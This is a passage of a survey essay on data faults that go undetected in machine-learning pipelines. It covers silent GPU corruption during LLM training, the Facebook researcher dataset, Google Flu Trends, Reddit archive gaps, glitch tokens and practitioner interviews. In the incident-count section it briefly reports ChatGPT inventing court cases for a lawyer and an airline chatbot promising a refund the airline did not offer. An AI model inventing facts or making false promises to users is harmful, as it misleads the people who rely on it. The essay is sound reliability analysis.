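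He also argues that the size of the system hid the fault, since a 40% drop can pass for normal variation when a company processes billions of events a day, but this is doubtful. Even if the daily counts varied by chance with a standard deviation of 15%, a 40% drop would be 2.7 standard deviations on the first day, and the average of four such days would be more than five standard deviations below normal. Elsewhere he gives a more likely explanation, that the company monitored whether the jobs ran but not what they produced. This is one engineer's recollection, and he does not date the incident. The counts went to clients' dashboards rather than to a model, but a model trained on the same tables would have received the same wrong numbers.

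### Processors that calculate wrongly

A defective processor can corrupt data even when the code is correct. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit and colleagues at Facebook, 2021) describes a processor that miscalculated powers of certain numbers. A program that used these calculations to work out file sizes sometimes got zero and skipped files it should have written. The machine's logs and health checks showed nothing unusual. To isolate the fault, engineers reduced a test program from 430,000 lines to 60.

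Such defects are rare in any one processor, but training a large language model occupies thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks. During training, the faults mostly alter numbers inside the calculation and leave the stored training data intact. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The monitor it describes found 18 incidents of silent corruption, caused by 13 faulty GPUs. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days in a job with 10,000 GPUs. Other companies have reported similar rates. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites six interruptions from this cause during 54 days of training at Meta and an estimate of one event every week or two at Google.

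Most of the incidents at ByteDance did not trigger the training software's alarms, which detect results such as infinity or "not a number". The loss is not a reliable signal either. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained the same model on each of them and on a healthy server. The loss curves were nearly identical even though the models' weights diverged.

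A model can end up with different weights without performing worse. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an existing language model to answer questions, most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's. Their answers differed from that model's no more than reshuffling the training data would have caused. But on one server, the loss jumped near the end of training on one set of questions, and the finished model got none of them right, compared with 91% for the healthy server's model. An ordinary test before release would catch a failure that extreme. The loss also jumped on two other servers, but earlier in training, and those models recovered.

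Researchers have also injected faults to find out which ones do lasting damage. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped single bits in small language models' calculations, at a higher rate than is known to occur in real hardware. All of these faults changed the weights, but most left the final loss close to normal. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults, likewise found that the loss often looked normal while corruption was present.

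Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, compared the largest disturbance during training with the one that remained at the end. Some faults caused a large jump in the loss that soon faded. Faults in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier tokens a language model draws on, caused only a small jump but the largest lasting change among faults in the model's forward calculation. An alarm triggered by sudden jumps would therefore react most strongly to the less harmful of these faults. But Altenbernd and colleagues found that faults in the forward calculation had little lasting effect and that the serious faults were in the calculation of weight updates. The two teams injected different kinds of faults into different models, so it isn't clear which result applies better to real chips.

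Testing hardware beforehand catches only some faulty GPUs. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and found that standard stress tests missed more than 60% of such devices. Lei and colleagues, at the same company, report that diagnostic tools detect about 70%. The two figures presumably refer to different tests and groups of devices, but at either rate many faulty GPUs pass. Only a quarter of the faults in Zheng and colleagues' records appeared before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared around a year later.

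Many of the faults are also intermittent. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the suspect calculation, some GPUs got it wrong every time and others in as few as one replay in 100 million. If a fault appears in one of 10,000 replays, engineers need about 23,000 replays for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. In one case, engineers restarted the same training job ten times. The loss jumped in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and then jumped again at different points in several later runs. A software bug would usually recur at the same point, so they began to suspect the hardware. Engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug before they consider a hardware fault.

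Fortunately, a calculation has an exact right answer, and the computer can work it out a second time. In this respect faulty processors resemble the resizing code that an engineer can check with a test image. Lei and colleagues make this affordable by looking for suspicious results cheaply and repeating only those calculations. One of their checks uses the fact that the row sums of a matrix product AB can also be calculated without the product, as A times the row sums of B. For

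A = (1 2; 3 4) and B = (5 6; 7 8),

where semicolons separate the rows, the product is (19 22; 43 50), with row sums of 41 and 93. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them gives 41 and 93 again. If a faulty chip returned 54 in place of 50, the second row would add up to 97 and reveal the error.

Training software rounds numbers so coarsely that the two sums often differ slightly even on healthy chips. Ma and colleagues found that checksums of this kind didn't detect faults reliably. The ByteDance system uses the more precise sums that modern GPUs keep internally. If the sums don't match, it repeats the calculation while the GPU would otherwise be idle, and reports a fault only if the results differ. Some steps already run twice to save memory, so for those it compares the two results. The system slowed training by 0.86%, equivalent to the work of 86 GPUs in a job with 10,000.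 After its introduction, other methods found only one further incident, though faults that every method missed would not appear in that count. Xia and colleagues' system, which always calculates the queries and keys twice, slowed the training of two small models by 1.65% to 6.76%.

### When to block a new model

Altenbernd and colleagues propose repeating the latest training step whenever their detector raises an alarm, so a false alarm wastes only one step. A recommender's operator can't repeat yesterday's user behaviour. If a check flags that data, the operator must usually choose between keeping the old model and releasing a new one that may have been trained on faulty data.

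Keeping the old model has a price too, because it doesn't know about new videos, new users or changed tastes. Let S be the cost of using the old model for one more day and B the additional cost of releasing a model trained on bad data. If P is the probability that the data are bad when an alarm goes off (the precision), releasing the new model costs PB on average and blocking it costs S. Blocking is therefore worthwhile if

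P > S/B.

Suppose a bad model would cost $100,000 and a one-day delay costs $10,000. Blocking then pays off when precision is above 10%, even if nearly nine in ten alarms are false. If the delay costs $30,000, precision has to exceed 30%. No single threshold suits every model. Shankar and colleagues tested three levels of severity because teams differ in what they tolerate.

S also grows with each day of blocking, and it grows fastest when the world has really changed. After a major app release, the logs may permanently differ from earlier ones. A monitor with fixed reference data would then keep blocking the models that have learned from the new logs.

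Engineers who see repeated false alarms learn to ignore the alerts, an effect the formula leaves out. Shankar and colleagues cite earlier research in which most engineering teams ignored data validation alerts, which gave them nothing to act on and took too much work to maintain. If engineers read only half the alerts from a detector that catches 95% of bad days, they act on about 48% of those days, fewer than with a detector that catches 60% and always gets a response.

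## Case reports from social media and web data

Researchers who study social media mostly work with data that a company or a volunteer has already collected. They don't see the pipeline or its alerts, so they can find a fault only by examining the finished data. Some of these faults lasted for years and affected published research or widely used language models before anyone described them.

### Half of Facebook's American users

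In February 2020, Facebook and the research consortium Social Science One gave academics access to a dataset about links on the platform. According to the announcement, which Price (2020) reproduces in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research*, the dataset covers 38 million web addresses that users had shared publicly more than 100 times. It contains more than ten trillion numbers showing what types of people had viewed, shared or liked each address.

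About half of US Facebook users were missing from the dataset used in *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* (Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner, 2021). Facebook scored users' political leaning from −2 (liberal) to 2 (conservative) based on the pages they followed. The dataset left out all US users without a score, along with everything they had viewed or clicked.

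A Facebook spokesperson spoke only of a "technical error". This pattern could come from an ordinary join that keeps only users who also appear in the table of political scores, much like the failed matches at InMarket. Such a join would also explain why, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, the data from other countries did not appear to be inaccurate, since Facebook calculated the score only for Americans.

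Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, found the error by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published. Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021) says these figures came from the Widely Viewed Content Report of August 2021. Facebook admitted the error on 10 September, on a call with roughly three dozen researchers, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*, which cites the Washington Post. The New York Times reported that the data had been in use for two years. The full dataset had been available for 19 months, so this figure may include earlier releases.

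Giglietto could make the comparison only because Facebook had published the report for an unrelated reason. *What content is popular on Facebook?* (Zuckerman, 2021) recounts a dispute between the company and the journalist Kevin Roose, whose lists of the most liked, shared and discussed stories featured a lot of far-right content. Facebook replied that the number of people who see a story is a better measure, and that mainstream news does much better on it. Facebook released a small part of those viewing figures in the report, and the error came to light about three weeks later.

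### What the correction changed

The best figures on the effect come from a group that had been studying a different flaw in the same dataset. Because the dataset contains only addresses with at least 100 public shares, it overstates the popularity of fake news, which people are more likely to share publicly than other pages they see. The group measured this with a panel from Nielsen, a market research company, and later repeated the analysis with Facebook's corrected data. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, give these shares of clicks for December 2018:

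| | Nielsen, all clicks from Facebook | Nielsen, only addresses in Facebook's dataset | Facebook's dataset, before correction | Facebook's dataset, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 2.5% | 7% | 10% | 7% |
| Other news | 24% | 39% | 38% | 36% |
| Not news | 74% | 55% | 52% | 57% |

The missing users had clicked on fake news much less than the others. Let x be their share of all clicks, and f the share of their clicks that went to fake news. Then

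(1 − x) × 10% + x × f = 7%.

f is 4% if they made half of all clicks and 2.5% if they made 40%. Because f can't be negative, they must have made roughly 30% or more, so they used Facebook a good deal but took little interest in politics.

The error made Facebook look worse than it was, which is evidence against at least one researcher's suspicion that the company was deliberately undermining their work. The error barely affected the group's main result. The 100-share rule still inflated the proportion of fake news, but by a factor of about three instead of four.

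The table also contains a warning that nobody recognised at the time. When the group first published its analysis, on 26 July 2021, the figure for the same set of addresses was 7% in the Nielsen data and 10% in Facebook's dataset. After the correction the two figures agreed exactly, so the missing users probably account for the three-point gap. But the two sources also differed in other ways, such as their coverage of phones and desktop computers, and the first paper had considered these as possible explanations. An independent source makes a fault visible, but people will attribute the difference to something harmless if they never expected the sources to match. A difference was harder to explain away in Giglietto's comparison because both sets of figures came from Facebook.

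Other studies were left with more doubtful results. Two weeks before the announcement, Bailey and colleagues presented a paper that found older and more conservative Americans were more likely to see potential misinformation. They had to add a note that their results covered only the half of US users with a political score. This may have little effect on comparisons between liberals and conservatives, which need the score anyway. Comparisons between age groups are less reliable, because users who follow no political pages may be older or younger than the rest. Researchers said they had lost months of work and that some doctoral degrees were at risk (Smith, 2021, *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*).

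### Checks that Facebook or its users could have run

Facebook could have found the fault before the release by comparing the number of US users included in the exported data with the number on the platform. The exported count was too low by half, a gap large enough to notice without a statistical test.

Outside researchers didn't have the true totals. Facebook had also added random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy, but this noise was far too small to hide the fault. Bailey and colleagues put US views of links to foxnews.com at between 22.2 and 22.3 billion, a range of less than half a percent.

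The researchers might still have noticed a missing category. Bailey and colleagues mention a group for users of unknown age, but the five values they describe for political leaning do not include "unknown". Facebook probably could not estimate the politics of every American user, so the researchers had reason to ask about this. A change between versions of the dataset would have been harder to investigate, because researchers could use the data only on Facebook's servers. Bailey and colleagues had kept no earlier copy and could not verify what Facebook had changed.

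Facebook said the repair would take weeks, and the data remain in use. *Beyond the share button* (Giglietto and Marino, 2026) analyses 130,448 widely shared web addresses from a dataset in the same family.

### A comparison that was available every week

Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its own figure, based on surveillance reports, about two weeks later. Google could therefore check nearly every prediction against an independent figure after a short wait, which isn't possible for most models.

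In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Google Flu Trends' estimate of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) shows that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011, so the error began about 18 months before the *Nature* report.

Lazer and colleagues think the most likely cause is changes to Google's own search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it had begun showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Someone with a cold who follows these suggestions may end up searching for flu treatments. These extra searches raise the model's estimate of flu even if flu cases have not risen. The search engineers were trying to improve the service, and Google reported 86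 changes to search in June and July 2012 alone.

The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, since Google never published the 45 search terms the model used. Using a public Google tool that finds searches following a given curve, Lazer and colleagues found that searches about flu treatments, and about how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors. The more common explanation, that alarming news made healthy people search for flu in the winter of 2012–13, can't account for errors that began more than a year earlier. The model had also handled earlier flu scares.

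The model also had a weakness unrelated to any change in the data. Its developers chose search terms from 50 million candidates to fit only 1,152 data points, and had to remove some, such as those about high school basketball, which has the same season as flu. The first version partly detected winter rather than flu, and it missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived outside the usual season. Some of the later errors may come from the same flaw.

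Subtracting the CDC's published figures from the model's published estimates would have revealed the bias. The estimates were too high in at least 100 of the 108 weeks, and therefore in at least 32 of the first 40. If a model's errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of this is about 1 in 11,000. The errors were correlated from week to week, which makes long runs more common, but 32 in 40 should still have prompted someone to investigate. The CDC's figures for those 40 weeks were complete by June 2012, eight months before Nature's report.

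The same comparison could have corrected most of the model's error. The model was off by an average of 0.49 percentage points, against 0.31 for a simple projection from older CDC figures. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23. Google revised the model in October 2013, but a follow-up listed in Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), *Twitter: Big Data Opportunities—Response*, is titled "Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick".

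### Gaps in numbered data

Sometimes missing records can be found without a second source because the data themselves show which records should exist. Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities, gives every submission and every comment the next number in a sequence.

In July 2015, the data scientist Jason Baumgartner used these numbers to download the whole site. His program requested items 100 at a time and saved whatever Reddit returned. He described the resulting dataset as containing every publicly available Reddit comment, and many researchers used it believing that it did.

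Three years later, Gaffney and Matias (2018) reported in *Caveat emptor, computational social science* that the archive was incomplete. While using it for their own research, they had plotted the daily activity of some randomly chosen communities. In several plots, comments began before submissions, although nobody can comment on a submission that doesn't exist. They then looked for gaps in the numbering and for comments that replied to something missing from the archive.

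Up to February 2016, the researchers counted 943,755 missing comments (0.043% of the total) and 1,539,583 missing submissions (0.65%). These are upper limits in one respect, because some of the missing numbers may never have belonged to a public post. When moderators made many communities private in a 2015 protest, the number of gaps jumped, and the program could not distinguish private posts from lost ones. But many gaps were real losses. On a first list of missing numbers that the researchers sent to Baumgartner, 15% of the comments and 47% of the submissions turned out to exist.

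*The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), an overview of research on the site, describes the gaps as small enough to disregard in large studies. It suggests that some come from the site's own technology, because a second download contained the same gaps. Disregarding them is probably fine for an average over the whole site, and a two-sample test would be unlikely to detect the loss of 0.65% of submissions.

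The gaps matter more when a study depends on particular users or communities, because the missing data is clustered. In 1,755 communities, at least 20% of the submissions were missing. User histories can be incomplete even if the gaps are spread evenly. If each comment has a 0.043% chance of being lost, a user with 1,600 comments has a 50% chance of missing at least one. That single gap may give a researcher the wrong date for when the user joined or left a community.

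Machine-learning models seem to be less affected by the gaps. One group had trained models on comments from communities known for hateful speech, and comments in one of these communities referred to almost 700,000 missing submissions. The group filled some of the gaps and found no substantial difference in the models' performance. This is to be expected, because the models were trained on comments, and only 1,100 of about 1.6 million comments were known to be missing.

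Baumgartner could have checked the numbered sequence for breaks on the day of release, since the check takes one pass through the data. After hearing from Gaffney and Matias, he downloaded the missing posts that Reddit could still supply. Copies from other sources may still have the gaps. The gaps grew worse in later releases, with about 36 million comments and 28 million submissions missing by June 2017. A study of posts about depression, *Emotional and cognitive changes surrounding online depression identity claims*, still listed gaps in the archive as a limitation in 2022.

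### Usernames without a meaning

Reddit also left an odd trace in OpenAI's language models. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before a model learns from it. The tokenizer's vocabulary comes from a large sample of text, and strings that occur very often in that sample get their own tokens. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

Users of one Reddit community count upwards together, one number per comment. The most active, davidjl123, has posted there 163,477 times, according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. The names of several such users occurred so often that they became tokens. Developers then trained the models on more carefully selected text, which probably contained few of these comments. If a token never occurs in the training text, the model gets no examples of how people use it.

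Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, came across the problem while working on something else. They were grouping tokens by the similarity of the lists of numbers a model uses to represent them. When they looked for the token nearest to the centre of each group, the same few strange strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", the username of one of the counters. They asked ChatGPT to repeat that string and it answered "distribute", and for another username it answered "182". An older GPT-3 model responded to some of the strings with evasions or insults.

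They then asked that GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary. It failed on a few thousand, and a second round with ChatGPT reduced these to 374. Most were fragments that the models completed into ordinary words, such as "website" for "bsite", but about 133 produced strange behaviour. This test needs no labels, because the correct output is the token itself.

GPT-2 came out in 2019, so the fault had existed for about four years when it was reported. Ordinary evaluations are unlikely to find it, because the average loss on a test text doesn't measure how a model handles tokens that the text doesn't contain, and few people type these names. OpenAI seems to have fixed ChatGPT within days of the report, but GPT-4 later misread " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL".

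A check that takes even less work is to count, before training begins, how often each token occurs in the training text. *Glitch Token Catalog*, a later investigation, did this with a public re-creation of GPT-2's training text. Most of the rarest tokens behaved abnormally in tests, and most of the known problem tokens were rare, with some exceptions. Rumbelow and Watkins call the mismatch between the two collections of text only a possible and partial explanation, and this count supports that explanation. As in a training-serving mismatch, each collection may have been fine for its own purpose.

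### A term that nobody coined

Counting doesn't help with text that is complete but wrong. In 2022, the journal *Environmental Science and Pollution Research* published a paper that mentioned "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that doesn't exist. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* reports that a Russian chemist noticed the phrase and told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraud in scientific papers.

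Magazinov found a possible origin for the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a two-column article from 1959. The word "vegetative" ends a line in the left column, opposite "electron microscopy" in the right one, so software that reads straight across the page joins them. He suggested that a language model had learned the phrase from the scanned text and that fraudulent authors had copied it from the model's output.

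Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reported that nearly two dozen articles contained the phrase or a close variant by February 2025. In April, *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traced it to AI training data and called it a "digital fossil". According to the AI Incident Database, GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 could reproduce the phrase in tests.

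It is less certain that the phrase originated with the scan. It also appears in papers from 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3 existed, and the database attributes those to a mistake in translating from Farsi into English. Retraction Watch reported in a follow-up that most of the affected articles had authors from Iran. This is consistent with a translation mistake, but also with Magazinov's suggestion that one network of authors kept copying the phrase. The models could have learned it from the scan, the mistranslated papers, or both. Tests of a finished model can show that it has learned the phrase, but they don't easily show which source it came from.

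If the scan caused the error, the best time to catch it was when the software extracted the page's text. As a reader commented under the Retraction Watch article, the sentences on that page make no sense when read across the column break. A language model would give a low probability to the words after the break on each line, so the check for gibberish might well have flagged the whole page. The check would probably fail on the later papers, where the phrase appears in an otherwise normal sentence and sounds like a real method, and where it took a reader who knew microscopy to catch it.

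Removing the error afterwards is difficult. Snoswell and colleagues, whose article also appeared in The Conversation, note that OpenAI and many other developers don't disclose precise details of their training data, so outsiders can't search it. They add that a keyword filter could catch a specific term. But someone has to know the term first, and a simple filter would remove every article that explains why the term is nonsense.

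### Which errors become case reports

All of these faults went unnoticed for more than a year, but these cases don't show that most faults do. Case reports cover only errors that somebody has found, and engineers who find a bug quickly usually fix it without writing a paper.

Published cases of late discovery do not show how often early detection works. Suppose 1,000 faults enter data pipelines in a year, and 10 of them are discovered after two years and published. Engineers might have caught 950 of the others within a day and never found 40, or caught 50 and never found 940. The published record would be the same 10 cases either way. Databases that count reported incidents have this problem too.

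Which errors become public also depends on who has access to the data or models. Outsiders discovered or publicised all of these errors, partly because they had that access and partly because they had reasons to publish. A similar fault in a private advertising or credit model could last just as long without becoming public. Some damage, such as that from training on short, popular posts, involves no error to report.

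The record also lacks very long delays, because a fault that began in 2020 and takes ten years to find can't appear in any collection of cases yet. The cases therefore can't be used to calculate how long a typical fault lasts. They do show that a fault in heavily used data can survive for years, even where a simple comparison or count would have revealed it.

The periods in the table run from the release of the data or model, or from the first known error, to the public report.

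| Case | Ordinary process that altered the data | Time unnoticed | Who noticed, and how | Effect on results | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's data for researchers | The dataset left out US users without a political score | 19 months to two years | An academic user, by comparison with a public Facebook report | Fake news made up 10% of clicks instead of 7% | Comparing the number of US users with the platform's total |
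| Google Flu Trends | Probably changes to Google's search service | About 18 months | Nature publicised the gap between Google's and the CDC's figures | Estimates too high in 100 of 108 weeks, at worst more than double | Weekly comparison with the CDC's figures |
| Reddit archive | The download missed some posts | About three years | Two academic users, from comments that seemed older than the first submission | High risk for studies of individual users, little change in one set of trained models | Looking for breaks in the numbering |
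| Username tokens | The vocabulary and the model came from different text | About four years | Two researchers, by chance | Models could not repeat certain strings | Counting each token in the training text |
| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | Probably a scan that merged two columns, a translation mistake, or both | At least five years | A chemist, by reading a paper | Language models can reproduce a meaningless term | For the scan, checking whether sentences make sense across each line |

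## Interviews with practitioners and counts of incidents

Many faults never become case reports, but the people who build and run the systems may remember them. Some researchers have interviewed these people, and others have collected incidents and counted them by how they were discovered. Both approaches have produced striking percentages, but these don't measure the share of data faults that escape early detection.

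### Data cascades

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people between May and July 2020. The interviewees built AI systems for purposes such as cancer detection, lending and wildlife protection. They worked in, or on projects in, India (23 people), the US (16), and Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda or Ghana (14).

The researchers define a data cascade as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues", which leave a growing amount of repair work. A data problem that someone fixes before it does damage is therefore not a cascade. Of the 53 people, 92% reported at least one cascade and 45.3% reported two or more. The table shows what triggered the cascades. Its regional columns give numbers of people, calculated from the published percentages.

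| Trigger | All 53 | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | US (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical conditions that the model was not ready for | 54.7% | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Developers' lack of knowledge of the field | 43.4% | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Conflicting rewards for developers and data collectors | 32.1% | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Many of the physical causes were tiny. In an Indian road safety project, the weather moved cameras slightly and the model failed to detect traffic violations. Specks of dust on images caused models for eye disease to fail. One developer warned that a drop of oil or water on an image can cause a model to misclassify it as cancer. Another team had cut into underground pipes to install water sensors and then found it hard to tell when the readings drifted.

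The other triggers produced errors too. Rangers told one team that its predictions of poaching sites were wrong, and most poaching attacks turned out to be missing from the data. In another wildlife project, data collectors often forgot to reset a GPS app, which then recorded a position every hour instead of every five minutes. A robotics team lost four months of medical data after collaborators changed the format without understanding how the team used it.

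The GPS fault would have been easy to catch. The app should deliver 12 positions an hour, so a script that counts them would have detected the problem on the first day. An operator could also check a traffic camera by comparing its view with a stored picture of the same junction.

### Why the signs came late

Cascades with physical causes took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after deployment. Sambasivan (2021), summarizing the study in *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*, attributes this to the noise of real environments. That explanation is incomplete, because noise present from the first day could in principle be found then.

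The interviews suggest further reasons why teams find noise late. Teams often collected training images under controlled conditions, so their tests contained no dust or bad lighting. After deployment, they had no direct measure of data quality and relied on the accuracy of the whole system, which is available only late and doesn't show which step went wrong. Teams mostly discovered documentation problems by chance, when someone looked through individual records.

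Part of the two or three years may also have passed before anything went wrong. A camera works until a storm moves it, and an eye scanner may produce good images until someone skips its yearly service. The study doesn't separate this time from the delay in detecting the problem.

Sambasivan and colleagues conclude that most cascades were avoidable. Teams with the fewest cascades ran their models often, worked closely with experts in the field, kept clear documentation and monitored incoming data. The conclusion is plausible, and hard to dispute for faults like the GPS setting, but only four of the 53 people reported no cascade, and the study doesn't show how many teams had each habit. Teams with more money may have had both better habits and fewer problems. The researchers add that avoiding cascades also depended on money, time, available experts and stable regulations.

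### What 53 interviews can show

The 92% is not an estimate for AI projects in general. The researchers recruited participants through developer communities, mailing lists and personal contacts, and those participants referred others. People who had experienced problems with bad data may have been more willing to give a 75-minute interview.

The period the figure covers is also unclear. The paper's introduction refers to cascades "in a given project", while its methods section describes counting each person's experiences. The share of people who had ever experienced a cascade could be much higher than the share of projects with one. If each project had a 40% chance of a cascade and a typical participant had worked on five projects, 92% of participants would have experienced at least one (1 − 0.6⁵).

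Memory can also make the figure too low, because nobody can report a fault that nobody has found. And the participants were developers, founders and researchers, so the nurses and rangers who collected much of the data had no chance to give their side. A developer may see a careless data collector where the collector sees unpaid extra work. (Some developers did acknowledge this.)

The regional differences are based on small numbers of interviews. Conflicting rewards came up in 8 of 14 interviews about Africa and 2 of 16 about the US. One likely reason is that most developers in Africa and India had to collect data from scratch with local partners, while those in the US mostly used existing sources.

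The interviews are better evidence of how faults arise than of how often they occur. Teams in different countries and fields described similar problems, so these are unlikely to be specific to one company.

### Many checks and no owner

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022). The engineers worked on applications including chatbots, autonomous vehicles and finance, and already watched for drops in performance after release as a standard part of their job. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), also based on 18 interviews with such engineers, reports that the main themes had emerged by the 16th, which researchers call saturation. This suggests that a few more interviews with similar people would add little, but it doesn't show how common each problem is.

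For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 people in nine organisations between April and June 2026. The interviews describe companies with plenty of checks but nobody responsible for the whole pipeline. Different teams own the sources, the models and the checks, so a defect can pass through several stages that each look correct.

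Suppose four teams process data in sequence, and each regards a loss of up to 3% of records as normal. If every stage loses 3%, no team sees anything unusual, but 11.5% of the records are missing at the end. Comparing the first count with the last would reveal the loss, but someone has to be responsible for doing it.

*Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) reports similar problems from 14 interviews in the EU. One participant said upstream teams don't always know what matters for the model, so they struggle to write useful checks. Another joked that retracing a dataset's full history would mean chasing "five different teams and seven different tools". One engineer's team diagrammed its data sources only after something had gone wrong. Participants said this work earned little recognition, so it mostly happened after an incident or before an audit. The interviews focused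 on legal compliance, and companies may document their data more carefully for other purposes.

Some teams use a model to check data that people have no time to inspect. One engineer told Gopinath and colleagues that annotators had misplaced lane markings in laser scans of roads. A script couldn't detect these errors, so the team trained a first model, ran it on all the data and re-examined the sequences with unusually high loss. Like the statistical search for wrong labels in ImageNet, this method misses mistakes that annotators make consistently.

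Another participant's company studied car crashes using data from devices in the vehicles, but the most severe crashes destroyed the devices. The participant estimated that the missing 10% of crashes accounted for 95% of fatal accidents. No check on the existing records would have solved this problem, because the company would need police or hospital records to find out what its data lacked.

Interviews about language-model data are still scarce. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) covers 19 practitioners in generative AI, all in the US and most working with text. Recruitment was difficult because companies regard their data practices as sensitive. In Gopinath and colleagues' study, more than half of the participants worked on cars or other safety-critical systems. One person who worked on language models called machine-written text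 "silver data" at best and feared an endless loop of models training on their own output, but did not report having observed model collapse.

Another participant described a fault that older pipelines didn't have. A coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software, kept notes from earlier work in a memory. The memory became corrupted, and the agent gave strange answers until someone cleared the memory. The source data were fine, so validation at the start of the pipeline would not have detected the problem. Only three participants discussed such memories in depth.

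### Nineteen of 36 public incidents

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) counts incidents instead of interviewing practitioners. Bajaj, an independent researcher, collected 36 public incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company reports, academic papers and the press, and added 14 composites based on anonymised company experience. She classified 19 of the 36 (53%) as silent, meaning that no alert fired. The numbers of silent incidents below are calculated from her percentages.

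| Type of failure | Public incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 8 |
| Connection between model and application | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 |
| Computing infrastructure | 4 | 0 |
| Change in the model's behaviour | 4 | 2 |

Evaluation failures are silent by definition, because the measurement that should have raised the alarm is itself broken. Of the 31 other incidents, 14 (45%) were silent. The paper is inconsistent on this point, since its abstract describes operational failures, such as a missing alert, as silent by definition, but that category contains no public incidents.

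Many of the incidents also have little to do with noise in data. In one, a lawyer submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented. In another, an airline's chatbot promised a refund that the airline did not offer. The collection also draws on the UK Post Office's Horizon scandal, which involved faulty accounting software, not machine learning. The 53% is therefore weak evidence about problems such as recompressed images or broken logs.

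The label "silent" is also uncertain. Bajaj assigned it alone. A second engineer classified 20 of the incidents by type of failure and agreed with her on all of them, but did not assess whether they were silent. One of her definitions adds that people discover silent failures only after weeks or months. If that were true of 19 of the 36 incidents, the median time to detection would be weeks, but she reports 72 hours. The count of 19 makes more sense as the number of incidents that triggered no alert, however quickly someone noticed them.

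The larger problem, as with case reports, is that some failures are more likely than others to become public. Suppose a company has 1,000 failures, of which 100 are silent. If one in ten silent failures becomes public, but only one in 100 of the others does, the public record contains 10 silent failures and 9 others. The silent share of the public record is then also 53%, although the true share is 10%. The public record can also understate the silent share, since a silent failure that nobody discovers is missing from both counts. Bajaj built the composites herself, so they can't correct for a bias in the public record, although she argues that the result is robust because including them changes it only to 52%.

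By contrast, *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems* (Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues) used a company's internal records to examine 156 high-severity incidents on a large platform that runs language models. It found that automatic monitoring had detected 74% of them. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), an earlier paper from Microsoft with the same number of incidents, reports that the people who labelled them agreed closely (0.89, where 1 is perfect).

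The 74% is consistent with Bajaj's count. Serving problems often cause error messages or slow responses, which are easy to monitor, and none of her four infrastructure failures was silent either. An internal record also contains only what employees recognised as an incident. If a wrong text encoding made answers slightly worse for a year, the error might never be recorded.

### Undetectable or merely unmonitored

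Bajaj's most useful contribution is a distinction between failures that no available signal could reveal and failures for which a suitable check exists but nobody has installed it. Let M be the set of measurements an operator has in place, and M* the set of all measurements that the system's observable signals would allow. For a failing system in state s, δ(s, M) is 1 if at least one measurement in M is outside its normal range, and 0 otherwise. A silent failure is then

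- undetectable ("structural") if δ(s, M*) = 0
- merely unmonitored ("incidental") if δ(s, M) = 0 but δ(s, M*) = 1.

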